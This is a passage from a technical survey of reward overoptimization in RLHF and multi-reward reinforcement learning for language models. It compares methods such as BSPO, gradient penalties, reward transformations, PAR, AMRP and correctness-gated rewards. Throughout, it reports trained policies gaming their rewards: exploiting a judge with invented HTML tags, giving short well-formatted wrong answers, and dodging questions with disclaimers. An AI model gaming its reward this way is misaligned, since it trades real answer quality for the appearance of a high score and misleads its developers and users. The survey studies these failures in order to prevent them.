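BSPO reached the highest gold score of any method, and its gold score rose along with its proxy reward for all three sizes of reward model. Most baselines overoptimized. Dai and colleagues tried several strengths of KL penalty and found that the gold score kept rising only while the policy stayed fairly close to the starting model. BSPO's gold score did not decline at larger KL divergences.

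BSPO also did better than ensembles of four reward models. Dai and colleagues suggest that all four can overrate the same unfamiliar answer, in which case neither the lowest score nor the level of disagreement reveals the error. This is compatible with the results of Coste and colleagues, who prevented the decline by combining an ensemble with a small KL penalty. The BSPO paper doesn't mention such a penalty when describing its ensemble baselines, but the published pseudocode for BSPO includes one.

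A further test used GPT-4o in place of human judges. PPO's rating, on a chess-style scale, went from 1,178 before training to 1,182 after 79 steps and 1,164 after 158. BSPO's rating was 1,225 and then 1,254 at the same steps, and its final policy won about 62 percent of comparisons with the starting model. These results support BSPO using a judge that played no part in training the reward model, but the test did not include the constrained and KL baselines.

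BSPO addresses only flawed components. If a brevity reward displaces correctness, the policy can omit useful intermediate steps without using any unsupported tokens. A developer using several learned reward models would also have to decide whether a token needs support from all the models' training sets or only some.

### Other ways to keep the policy where rewards are reliable

Distance from the starting model, like the reward value, doesn't identify a unique policy. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang et al., 2025) shows this by retraining the reward model to give lower scores to the answers that best-of-n sampling selects, while still fitting the preference data. A summarization policy then trained without a KL penalty ended far from the data in KL divergence but performed well. The win rate of best-of-n sampling against human-written summaries also rose from 32.0 to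 39.2 percent.

Other researchers keep a distance penalty but change how they measure it. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses the chi-squared divergence to discourage a policy from moving away from answers that the data cover. This divergence depends on the probability ratio itself, while KL divergence depends on the ratio's logarithm. When an answer becomes 100 times as likely, the logarithm is only 4.6, so the chi-squared penalty is much larger for answers that the starting model rarely gave. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) applies a constraint within the reward model's internal representation of answers, which is meant to leave the policy freer than a KL penalty does.

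A developer can also retrain the reward model so that the region where it is reliable moves with the policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does this in stages, giving more weight to existing examples that resemble the current policy's answers. The method needs no new preference data.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calculate for each answer how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to reverse the sign of the answer's advantage. They give less weight to answers whose sign is easy to reverse. Suppose an answer has an advantage of 0.5, and its internal representation is a distance of 2 from the group's average. The required change is 0.5/2, or 0.25. If the developer allows for an error of 0.1, the answer's weight is 1 − 0.1/0.25,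 or 0.6. The method beat BSPO and the other baselines in most settings, though the team used its own implementation of BSPO.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) steer training towards regions where small changes to the policy have little effect on its reward. They do this by subtracting a penalty proportional to the squared size of the reward's gradient. They reason that true quality usually changes gradually between similar answers, so if a proxy gives two similar answers very different scores, at least one score is probably wrong. A policy on a sharp peak of the proxy is therefore likely to be exploiting an error.

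The penalty needs a second gradient calculation at slightly shifted parameters. In the mathematics runs, this raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small addition to the 7.4 seconds spent generating answers. On a set of general instructions, a 3-billion-parameter policy trained with the penalty won 59.2 percent of comparisons with reference answers, against 52.8 percent with a KL penalty and 44.2 percent with neither. The judge was the same model that had supplied the training preferences, so the result provides little evidence about errors in that model's preferences.

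The experiments on GSM8K include a composite reward for correctness and format. In a second version, a language model judged correctness and scored each answer from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of test problems that the policy actually solved.

| Regularization | Rule-based reward, 0.5B policy | Rule-based reward, 1.5B policy | Judge's reward, 0.5B policy | Judge's reward, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
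| None | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The judge was flawed, and without regularization, policies learned to exploit it with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. In the rule-based version, both components were valid, but the unregularized 0.5B policy optimized format at the expense of correctness. The gradient penalty improved accuracy and slightly lowered the format score, so it can reduce the displacement of one valid component by another as well as the exploitation of a flawed one. The theory doesn't explain the reduced displacement, because it concerns errors in the proxy.

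The size of the gradient could also supplement a threshold, since two policies with the same average reward might differ on it. In the runs with a judge, it rose when the policy began to exploit the reward, and measuring it requires no gold model or human ratings. But a reward can be wrong across a wide, flat region. Ackermann and colleagues saw no such case, but they warn that the gradient would then be misleading and the penalty could steer the policy towards the error.

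## Reducing the pay for a reward as it rises

Constrained PPO and BSPO both need a boundary, either a score or a set of tokens, beyond which a reward stops being reliable. A softer approach lets the policy raise every component but gives less credit for each further gain. The developer still has to decide what counts as a good score, but a rough estimate may be enough because the credit changes gradually around it.

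Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed this for a model that had to be both helpful and harmless. They replace each learned reward r with

u = log σ(r − r_ref)

Here r_ref is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

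### From a score to the chance of being good

The formula follows from the Bradley-Terry model, which developers usually use to fit reward models. In this model, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is σ(r_A − r_B). Wang and colleagues call an answer good if people would prefer it to the reference answer, so its chance of being good is σ(r − r_ref).

The goal is a policy that behaves like the starting model with its bad answers filtered out. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each answer should then be proportional to π₀ × σ(r − r_ref), where π₀ is its probability under the starting model and σ(r − r_ref) is the modeled probability that it is good. Training on a reward u with a KL penalty of strength γ ideally gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀ × e^(u/γ). When γ is 1, the two expressions match if u = log σ(r − r_ref). Smaller values of γ make the filter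 stricter.

The slope of u is 1 − σ(r − r_ref), which is about 0.95 when the answer scores three points below the reference, 0.5 at the reference and 0.05 three points above it. The raw reward has a slope of 1 everywhere. Suppose one answer has a 99 percent chance of beating the reference and another has a 99.9 percent chance. With γ = 1, training on raw rewards multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by 10, while training on transformed rewards multiplies it by only 1.01. The smaller change is safer because a reward model probably can't tell two such answers apart reliably.

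The reference, r_ref, has to depend on the prompt. Adding the same number to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the Bradley-Terry predictions unchanged, so a score of 2 might be excellent for one prompt and poor for another. In a test on helpfulness, the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of 0 did worse than the raw reward. Subtracting r_ref without the log-sigmoid made no difference, because it shifts the scores of all answers to a prompt equally.

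### Why the sum asks for both qualities

Adding two logarithms is the same as multiplying what is inside them:

log σ(a) + log σ(b) = log[σ(a) × σ(b)]

If the judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given prompt and answer, the product of the two probabilities is the probability that the answer is good in both respects. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two answers that have the same total raw reward relative to the references.

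| Answer | Chance of being good on A | Chance of being good on B | Sum of raw rewards | Chance of being good on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 90% | 90% | 4.39 | 81% |
| Lopsided | 45% | 99% | 4.39 | 45% |

Training on the raw sum favors neither answer, but training on the transformed sum raises the probability of the balanced answer relative to the lopsided one by a factor of about 1.8. The transformed sum is still only as accurate as the two reward models, so if both overrate long answers, it will too.

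The transformation also penalizes inconsistency between answers. A policy that scores three points above the reference half the time and three points below it the other half has the same average raw reward as one that always matches the reference, but a lower average transformed reward (−1.55 versus −0.69). The two policies are equivalent under constraints on average raw reward, such as the dialogue thresholds.

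### Results on helpfulness and harmlessness

Wang and colleagues used about 44,000 preference pairs for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness, and trained the reward models on half of each set. The reward models had 220 million parameters, and the policy was a small version of Google's PaLM 2. They trained the policy with PPO for 20,000 steps at several strengths of KL penalty.

When each reward was used alone, the reference for harmlessness was a stock reply such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt, estimated from 64 sampled answers. Policies trained on the transformed reward won more comparisons than those trained on the raw reward at every KL divergence, according to both a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 judge. They also had fewer very low and very high scores. Policies trained on raw rewards learned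 to format answers as lists and to tell users to consult a doctor, therapist or lawyer. Both were much less common with the transformed reward.

For the combined task, Wang and colleagues compared an unweighted sum of transformed rewards with the best of nine weighted sums of raw rewards. An answer counted as a win only if it beat the starting model's median on both qualities. The transformed sum again did better throughout, including in best-of-n sampling with up to 191 answers. Near the starting model, where there was little overoptimization, its advantage probably came from favoring answers with both qualities. Further from the starting model, the raw sum's results got worse and the gap widened.

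Training on the raw sum produced both displacement and exploitation. The policy raised harmlessness to very high levels even when harmlessness had the smaller weight, then exploited the helpfulness reward more heavily, which kept the helpfulness score up. A larger reward model judged this comparison, but it was trained on the same preference data and could miss errors that came from the data.

The references replaced the weights as the way to balance the two components. Lowering one component's reference makes further gains in it lose value sooner, which shifts training towards the other. Wang and colleagues used the median for both components in best-of-n sampling, but raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile for PPO. They chose these levels by looking at which weights had worked best for the raw sum, so the method still involved some tuning.

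### Paying more below a satisfactory level

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, take their transformation from economics. Under the Inada conditions, a standard set of assumptions about utility, each extra loaf of bread adds less satisfaction than the one before, and the first crumbs are worth a great deal to someone who is starving. Their version has a satisfactory level τ, a penalty factor β and a flattening parameter γ, which is unrelated to the KL strength above:

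- above τ: ((r − τ + 1)^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), or log(r − τ + 1) when γ = 1
- at or below τ: β(r − τ)

They trained Gemma 2B on the sum of a helpfulness reward and a harmlessness reward, and transformed only the harmlessness reward. They chose β = 2, γ = 1 and τ = 0 with a small grid search. With these values, the transformed reward has a slope of 2 below the satisfactory level, and the slope falls from 1 towards zero above that level. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model compared the answers with those of a policy trained on the untransformed sum. The first row of the table shows the full method, and the other two rows each remove one half of it. Win rates exclude ties.

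| Pay below τ | Pay above τ | Harmlessness wins | Harmlessness ties | Helpfulness wins | Helpfulness ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | Flattened | 75% | 55% | 52% | 19% |
| Unchanged | Flattened | 88% | 82% | 7% | 45% |
| Doubled | Unchanged | 65% | 52% | 60% | 16% |

The extra penalty for low scores mattered more than the flattening. Without the flattening, the policy lost some harmlessness but gained helpfulness. Its average over the two was slightly higher than the full method's if ties count as half a win. Without the extra penalty, the policy dodged so many questions that it almost never won on helpfulness. The formula doesn't readily explain this result, since flattening the harmlessness reward should have given helpfulness more influence. The table gives one result per setting, so chance differences between training runs may partly explain it.

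The baseline policy's answers show the problem the transformation was meant to address. When asked about hot dog toppings, it offered no suggestions, added a smiley face and ended with a disclaimer that it was not a doctor. The policy trained with the transformed reward suggested onions and garlic powder.

Setting τ to 0 for every prompt is in some tension with the finding that a fixed reference hurt the log-sigmoid. Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe their empirically chosen threshold as more principled and scalable than a context-dependent one, but they also say more work is needed on how to choose τ.

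### Rewards between 0 and 1

The log-sigmoid has an upper limit of 0 but no lower limit, so one terrible answer can produce a large negative reward. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) drop the logarithm and use σ(r − r_ref), averaged over one or more reference answers from the starting model. They call this Preference as Reward (PAR) because it is the reward model's estimate of the chance that people prefer the new answer to the reference. They argue that a bounded reward makes it easier for PPO's value network to estimate future reward.

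Without the logarithm, the slope is different for bad answers. The table assumes that τ equals the reference score.

| Transformation | Slope 3 points below | Slope at the reference | Slope 3 points above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Log-sigmoid | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Utility-inspired (β = 2, γ = 1) | 2 | 2 below, 1 above | 0.25 |
| PAR | 0.045 | 0.25 | 0.045 |

PAR increases the reward as little for improving a very bad answer as for improving a very good one. Adding PAR rewards also doesn't require an answer to be good on every quality. An answer with a 99.5 percent chance of being good on one quality and a 1 percent chance on another totals 1.005, slightly more than the total of 1 for an answer with a 50 percent chance on each. The log-sigmoid strongly favors the second answer. Fu and colleagues tested PAR only with a single reward model, where this problem with adding rewards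 can't appear.

In their main comparison, they trained Gemma2-2B using PPO with a weak KL penalty for one pass through the prompts. The language model DeepSeek-V3 then compared the trained model's answers with those of the starting model, with an adjustment for length.

| Reward | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Raw | 0.1% |
| Log-sigmoid, 85th-percentile reference | 47.6% |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
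| PAR | 70.8% |

These results compare the methods at a fixed point in training, not at each method's best checkpoint. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve peak performance. Its main benefit is that quality stays high for longer, so the exact stopping time matters less. The log-sigmoid may have done poorly because its quality declined sooner under this weak KL penalty, whereas Wang and colleagues had compared rewards at matched KL divergences.

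PAR also keeps rewarding higher scores after they become doubtful. Fu and colleagues found that the estimated preference tracked DeepSeek-V3's judgments up to about 0.8, after which the relationship weakened. At 0.8, PAR's slope is 0.16, still almost two-thirds of its maximum.

The effect was smaller with GRPO. In a run with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the win rate fell from about 68 to 52 percent with the raw reward and ended near 62 percent with PAR. With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, the raw reward finished slightly ahead, at 84 percent to PAR's 81. Fu and colleagues suggest that PAR helps less because GRPO has no value network to stabilize. GRPO also divides by the spread of rewards, which can undo the flattening. If two answers score 3 and 4 points above the reference, their PAR rewards are 0.953 and 0.982, but in a group of two their advantages are still −1 and +1, the same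 as with raw rewards.

A theoretical result supports the general shape of PAR but not its choice of reference. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved that, among rewards between 0 and a fixed bound, the one that gives users the most value under a KL penalty is a step function that is zero for answers below a prompt-specific threshold and equal to the bound for answers above it. The threshold equals the average value of the resulting policy's answers, and a developer can estimate it from ten samples per prompt. They softened the step into a sigmoid and used it to steer a fixed model as it generated text. With one steering method, the average reward was 3.37 with the computed threshold, 3.18 with the starting model's mean as the threshold, and 2.96 with a simple cap on the reward. However, the proof assumes that the learned reward is the user's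 true preference, so the threshold is set for efficient optimization, and the reward model could already be unreliable there.

### Flattening by the average

None of these formulas can flatten a yes-or-no component. If a format check gives 0 or 1, any transformation replaces those two numbers with two others, which is the same as changing the weight. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead reduces the weight according to the batch average. It first standardizes each component within its group of answers, as GDPO does, then multiplies the component's weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the component's average as a fraction of its possible range. With γ = 0.75, a format reward averaging 0.95 keeps 11 percent of its weight, while a correctness reward averaging 0.4 keeps 68 percent. Because the reduction comes after standardization, standardization can't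 cancel it.

On mathematics problems, the method was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, but more of its answers exceeded the length limit in 10 of them. A separate comparison included SAW, which adjusts weights by the variability of each reward. At almost the same average answer length, the method's accuracy was 49.9 percent and SAW's was 47.4 percent, a gap about as large as the variation between training runs.

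The rule treats a component far from its maximum as having room to improve. Wang, Chen and colleagues warn that the achievable improvement can be smaller than the distance to the maximum. If no policy could push a reward's average above 0.6, then with γ = 0.75 the reward would keep at least half its weight indefinitely, even after useful progress had ended.

### Ceilings that differ by prompt

Achievable scores also vary between prompts. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* attributes overoptimization in image generators mainly to this variation. Using 50 images for each of 20 prompts, it shows that the range and maximum of the same reward differ from prompt to prompt. It argues that if training aims for one global reward level, some prompts can reach it only through images that exploit the reward.

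The published objective, C − Σw·R, doesn't quite support this. The global bound C is a constant, so it has no effect on the gradient, and training would be identical for any value of C. The argument works better for an objective that measures distance from a target, such as (C − R)², because the gradient then keeps pushing R up when the target is unreachable.

The proposed method gives each prompt its own targets. It generates 50 images per prompt and keeps those on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other image scores higher on one reward and at least as high on the rest. It then pairs the scores of new images with scores on the frontier using optimal transport, a technique for matching two sets of points at the lowest total distance, and training reduces the distances. Every 100 steps, GPT-4o inspects sample images and removes any reward that seems to be causing visible damage. In the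 reported run, it removed two of the four rewards.

The comparison below counts how often an image beat the original model's image on all four rewards, or lost on all four.

| Method | Better on all four | Worse on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Best of four fixed weightings | 13.4% | 2.6% |
| Prompt-specific bounds, combined into one target | 13.7% | 3.5% |
| Prompt-specific bounds, one target per reward | 10.8% | 6.7% |
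| Full method | 17.1% | 2.4% |

Human judges preferred the full method's images to those from fixed weighting in about 80 percent of comparisons. But prompt-specific bounds alone made little difference, and separate targets for each reward did worse than fixed weights, possibly because each reward's best score came from a different image, so no single image could reach all the targets. Removing harmful rewards clearly helped. Adding the GPT-4o check to the version with precomputed targets raised the share of images that were better on all four from 7.4 to 14.9 percent. The evidence for the matching step is limited to images, and an optimal-transport rule failed in a later test of brevity rewards.

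A threshold set on the average score can be wrong for individual prompts. Suppose METEOR stops being useful at 0.16 for half the prompts in the dialogue task and at 0.30 for the other half. The correct average is 0.23, but a policy that scores 0.23 on every prompt overshoots on half of them and falls short on the rest. The correct average also changes with the mix of prompts. If 80 percent are of the first kind, it drops to 0.19, even though the reward is the same.

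A prompt-specific reference avoids the averaging but doesn't locate these limits. The 85th percentile of the starting model's scores reflects what that model can already do. Finding the point where a higher score stops meaning a better answer requires a separate measure of quality.

### Reference levels compared with thresholds

The constructed example from the first section shows how precisely a reference level must be set. Quality peaked at 4.5, when the rewards 3d₁ and d₂ were 4.5 and 1.5, respectively. The table shows a policy moving further from the starting model while maximizing the sum of the log-sigmoid-transformed rewards at each KL divergence.

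| Reference levels | Best quality on the way | Quality at KL 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain sum) | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 0 and 0 (the starting scores) | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| 4.5 and 1.5 (the proxy points) | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| 9 and 3 (twice the proxy points) | 3.5 | 2.6 |

Setting the references at the starting scores gives almost the same peak quality as setting them at the exact proxy points, so a developer could get most of the benefit without measuring quality. References that are far too high lose this benefit because the rewards stay on the steep part of the curve for too long. Quality eventually falls in every case. The transformed reward always increases with a component's score, whereas a learned multiplier can turn negative and push an overshooting component back down. A transformed reward therefore still needs a KL penalty or a stopping rule when its components are flawed measures.

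Flattening works better against displacement. If quality in the example is the smaller of d₁ and d₂, neither component is misleading by itself. At KL 10, the plain sum then gives a quality of 1, an equal split gives 2.24, and the log-sigmoid with references of 4.5 and 1.5 gives 2.2. With those references, quality keeps rising as the policy moves further. With both references at 0, the log-sigmoid gives only 1.5 at KL 10, because component 1 passes its reference quickly and training then puts too much weight on component 2.

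## Format, length and conduct rewards that rose while accuracy fell

A model can improve on one reward component while getting worse on another, even when simple rules compute every score exactly. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematics problems with three rule-based rewards. When the rewards had fixed, equal weights, accuracy fell while the total reward rose.

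### How short wrong answers took over

Each answer could earn up to one point from each reward:

- **accuracy:** 1 if the final answer matches the key, otherwise 0
- **format:** 1 if the response has a reasoning block followed by an answer block, both correctly tagged, otherwise 0
- **length:** 1 for up to 2,800 tokens, falling steadily to 0 at 3,000 tokens, the maximum response length

Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 10,000 problems, using GRPO with eight answers per problem. The rewards diverged sharply within five training steps.

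| | Step 35 | Step 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 1.445 | 1.973 |
| Accuracy | 0.258 | 0.090 |
| Format plus length | 1.187 | 1.883 |

The format and length rewards together rose about four times as much as the accuracy reward fell. Answers became much shorter. The most common kind of answer was wrong but well formatted and within the length limit, which earns 2 out of 3 points.

An answer of 2,700 tokens still gets the full length point, so the length reward doesn't require very short answers. But an answer that hits the maximum before it finishes loses the length point, the format point (because it never closes its tags) and usually the accuracy point. Suppose a full attempt at a hard problem finishes in time with probability q, and is right whenever it finishes. Its average reward is 3q. A quick, well-formatted guess that is almost always wrong gets 2, so guessing scores higher unless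 q is above two-thirds. On AIME, a set of hard competition problems, the model's average length score before training was 26 percent, so most full attempts were too long.

On the easier MATH-500 problems, the length score before training was 87 percent, so full attempts should have earned more reward than guesses. Accuracy still fell from 86.4 to 72.0 percent. The model may have extended its habit of answering briefly from hard problems to easier ones.

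GRPO makes it hard to recover because it learns only from differences within a group. If all eight answers are wrong, well formatted and short, they all score 2 and the model learns nothing from the group. When each answer has a 25.8 percent chance of being right, about 9 percent of groups contain no right answer. At 9.0 percent accuracy, 47 percent of groups contain none, and the real share is probably higher because right answers cluster on easy problems. Even a right answer scores only 2 if it lacks the tags, the same as a short, well-formatted wrong answer. If it also runs to the maximum length, it scores 1, and training makes it less likely.

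Yuan and colleagues call this aggregation-induced reward hacking, because every component is valid and the harm comes from adding them. A correct, well-formatted answer still earns the highest total, but a well-formatted wrong answer gets full credit for its format. A developer who valued the three scores equally would have to count steps 35 to 40 as progress.

### Weights that follow the scores

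Their remedy, adaptive multi-reward projection (AMRP), recalculates the weights during training. It keeps a running estimate of each component's average μ, its spread across answers σ, and the latest change in its average Δ. With K components, the weight on component i is

wᵢ = K × uᵢ / (u₁ + … + u_K), where uᵢ = Sᵢ × Vᵢ × Pᵢ.

In the main mathematics run, the three signals were:

- **shortfall:** S = softplus(5(μ̄ − μ)), where μ̄ is the average over all components
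- **volatility:** V = 1 + σ/μ, with a tiny constant added to μ to avoid dividing by zero
- **progress:** P = softplus(−5Δ)

The function softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ) is always positive and increases with x, so a component gains weight if it scores below the others, varies a lot relative to its average, or has stopped improving.

Suppose the average rewards are 0.09 for accuracy and 0.94 each for format and length, roughly as at step 40, and none is changing. If the length reward varies like a yes-or-no score, the formula gives accuracy a weight of 2.87 and the other two about 0.07 each. A short, well-formatted wrong answer then earns 0.13 instead of 2.

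For a yes-or-no reward, volatility is a second measure of shortfall, because σ/μ equals √((1 − μ)/μ), which depends only on the average. Progress has little influence at these settings. If a component's running average drops by 0.02 in one step, its P rises by only about 7 percent.

The table gives average test scores over MATH-500, AIME and AMC, which are all sets of competition problems. DRBO, an earlier adaptive method by Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), has two versions.

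| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 |
| Fixed, equal | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 |
| Fixed, accuracy counted double | 45.92 | 97.17 | 97.06 |
| DRBO, favoring low scores | 43.52 | 97.03 | 96.91 |
| DRBO, favoring recent improvement | 51.15 | 95.59 | 95.48 |
| AMRP | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 |

Doubling accuracy's relative weight recovered less than half of the loss. In the guessing example, this doubling lowers the break-even q only from two-thirds to one-half, which is still too high for most AIME problems. The average of the three scores would also be a poor guide for choosing a model, because it is much higher for fixed equal weights (75.35) than for AMRP (66.75).

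These results are good evidence that AMRP avoids most of the damage from fixed weights under GRPO, but the gain over the starting model is less certain. With the other settings Yuan and colleagues tried, accuracy ranged from 54.45 to 59.09, and the lowest results were slightly below the starting model's. The settings they report were the best of those tested on the same problems. Each result comes from one run, and AIME, which has only 30 distinct problems, counts for a third of the average. Removing any one signal lowered accuracy by 3.6 to 4.5 points, even when the signal was progress, which hardly changes the weights, so differences of this size may be partly chance.

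Like the other methods that adjust weights during a run, AMRP doesn't estimate where a component stops being useful. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it also doesn't validate the rewards themselves.

### The same weights with PPO and GDPO

With the same fixed weights, average accuracy ended at 54.34 under PPO and 52.54 under GDPO, but 37.53 under GRPO, so adding up the rewards can't fully explain GRPO's low accuracy. PPO may have done less harm partly because it optimized format less, reaching a format score of only 53. GDPO reached 86, so it is the more informative comparison with GRPO.

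*GDPO* standardizes each reward separately within the group before adding them. Suppose that, of eight short answers, one is right but badly formatted, four are wrong but well formatted, and three are both wrong and badly formatted. Under GRPO, the right answer and the four well-formatted ones have the same total reward, so each gets an advantage of 0.77. Under GDPO, before its final rescaling, the right answer gets 1.65 and each well-formatted wrong answer gets 0.62, because fewer answers in the group are right than well formatted.

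AMRP raised accuracy by about 3 points with PPO, to 57.79, and by about 5 points with GDPO, to 57.24, compared with 23 points with GRPO.

### Citations and open-ended answers

Yuan and colleagues also trained models to answer questions from three retrieved passages, with equally weighted rewards for correctness and citation quality. They used ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, and ELI5, a set of requests for explanations. Each cell gives correctness, then citation quality.

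| Model and questions | Before training | Fixed weights | AMRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ASQA | 52.1 / 57.9 | 58.8 / 82.8 | 63.9 / 89.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, ELI5 | 22.2 / 39.0 | 18.0 / 44.6 | 23.5 / 59.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ASQA | 45.8 / 54.7 | 60.0 / 90.3 | 66.1 / 93.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ELI5 | 21.7 / 38.9 | 14.8 / 71.7 | 65.3 / 77.0 |

Fixed weights reduced correctness only on ELI5. On ASQA, citation and correctness scores rose together, so a citation reward doesn't always reduce correctness. In one example where it did, the passages contained the answer, "Rob Davies". The model cited the relevant document and fluently described Britain's Department of Trade and Industry, but never gave the name.

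Llama's correctness score on ELI5 tripled under AMRP. An automatic checker measured this score by testing whether an answer supports a set of reference claims. The same measure was also a training reward, so some of the increase could come from Llama learning what the checker accepts.

In the open-ended task, ArmoRM, a learned reward model, scored answers for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. These scores were highly correlated, so raising one usually raised the others, and fixed weights left little imbalance to correct. Qwen's average score rose from 57.91 before training to 78.92 with fixed weights and 79.50 with AMRP. For Llama, the figures were 77.75, 81.01 and 81.55.

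ArmoRM also scored the test answers, so the experiment can't show whether Qwen's 21-point gain or AMRP's extra half-point reflects better answers.

### A search agent with better conduct and worse answers

Rewards for good conduct can cause the same problem in an agent that uses tools. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a 4-billion-parameter agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. Rewarding correctness alone had left it on a plateau, so Verma added four components intended to teach better searching:

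reward = F1 + grounding − cost − redundancy − invalid actions

Each added term has its own weight. F1 measures correctness, from 0 to 1, by the word overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer. Grounding measures how much of the answer appears in the retrieved passages. The other three terms penalize many tool calls, near-duplicate queries and malformed tool calls.

| Step | Training score | Exactly correct answers | What else happened |
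|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising | 26.8% | Grounding improved |
| 1,000 | About 0.50 | 19.9% | Grounding was about 88%, with about one search per question |
| 1,302 | Collapsed | Poor | Answers grew until they hit the length limit |
| 1,416 | Collapsed again | Poor | Verma had doubled the length limit |

Verma says the conduct scores were still climbing around step 1,302 while accuracy fell. But accuracy had already dropped by step 1,000, so the problem began earlier, and the training score collapsed at step 1,302. Verma also says the agent learned to search a lot, but the table shows about one search per question. The penalties on cost and redundancy would encourage a single search, which is too few for questions that require combining facts from several pages.

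The fall in accuracy may be less certain than it looks in the table, because Verma's early evaluations used about 36 questions per dataset. If the figures of 26.8 and 19.9 percent come from six such sets, the difference is less than two standard errors. Verma found the same weakness in later results, when a score of 66.7 percent on one dataset fell to 55.6 percent with 500 questions.

Verma attributes the failure to each component adding reward independently of the others. An agent could earn the conduct points without answering correctly, and they were easier to earn than the points for accuracy. Changing the weights would only change which combination of easy points gave the highest reward. Doubling the length limit didn't prevent another collapse, which counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that answers were being cut off.

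### Paying for conduct only when the answer is right

The repair multiplies all four conduct terms by a gate that depends on correctness:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (grounding − cost − redundancy − invalid actions)

Here σ is the sigmoid function. The gate is 0 when F1 is 0, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when F1 is 1. Suppose one answer is completely wrong but has conduct terms totaling 0.8, while another has an F1 of 0.7 and a conduct total of 0. The plain sum ranks the wrong answer higher, 0.8 to 0.7. With the gate, the wrong answer scores 0 and the other still scores 0.7.

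The practical benefit of a smooth gate over an on-off switch is that partly correct answers earn some credit for good conduct. Verma argues that the smooth gate is better because it keeps the reward differentiable, but GRPO never differentiates the reward.

The gate also removes the penalties from wrong answers. An agent loses nothing for twenty redundant searches if its answer has no overlap with the reference. If the conduct total for a perfect answer is below −1.37, that answer earns less than a completely wrong one, so the penalties need a limit. In later advice on web agents, Verma recommends always penalizing invalid, unsafe and repeated actions, and gating only secondary goals such as efficiency. *LexiHorizon* (2026), which describes another search agent, similarly multiplies a bonus for search effort by the correctness score but adds separate penalties for malformed or repetitive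 behavior. *SAAS* (2026) applies its penalty for unnecessary searching only to fully correct answers, which leaves the agent free to search more on questions it can't yet answer.

Verma's comparison runs suggest that the gate was only part of the repair:

- **No gate:** the agent kept training but did worse.
- **F1 alone:** the agent made too many searches and collapsed by about step 600.
- **No Clip-Cov:** accuracy swung up and down. Clip-Cov limits updates on tokens that the policy is rapidly becoming certain about, so it keeps exploring.

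The run without the gate apparently kept Clip-Cov and didn't collapse, so the earlier collapse probably had more than one cause. Verma concludes that the gate improves training quality and the conduct rewards help prevent collapse, so deleting those rewards would have been the wrong fix.

Standardizing each component separately, much as GDPO does, also failed for Verma. None of the four versions beat the gated reward, though one crashed and another ran out of memory. Verma thinks the method failed because it gave correctness no more influence than any of the four conduct terms. In Yuan's mathematics runs, standardization instead strengthened the signal from rare correct answers. Whether standardization helps depends on how much influence correctness had in the original sum.

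A gate is of little use when a model almost never succeeds, because it blocks nearly all the conduct rewards. Verma suggests training on example answers first, or giving partial credit. A similar problem arises when format is the gate. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes a common reward for search agents, which is F1 multiplied by a yes-or-no format score. This denies reward to right answers in the wrong format as well as to well-formatted wrong answers. Before training, only about a quarter of Qwen3-4B-Instruct's answers had the format that Yuan and colleagues required.

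### Whether a format score has a proxy point

Accuracy fell as Yuan's format score rose, even though the score measures exactly what it is supposed to. If this score had a proxy point, accuracy should start to fall at about the same format score in different runs. The results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct don't show this.

| Training | Format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, DRBO favoring low scores | 2.4 | 55.7 |
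| PPO, fixed weights | 53.5 | 54.3 |
| GRPO, AMRP | 70.2 | 60.7 |
| GDPO, fixed weights | 86.2 | 52.5 |
| GRPO, fixed weights | 94.4 | 37.5 |
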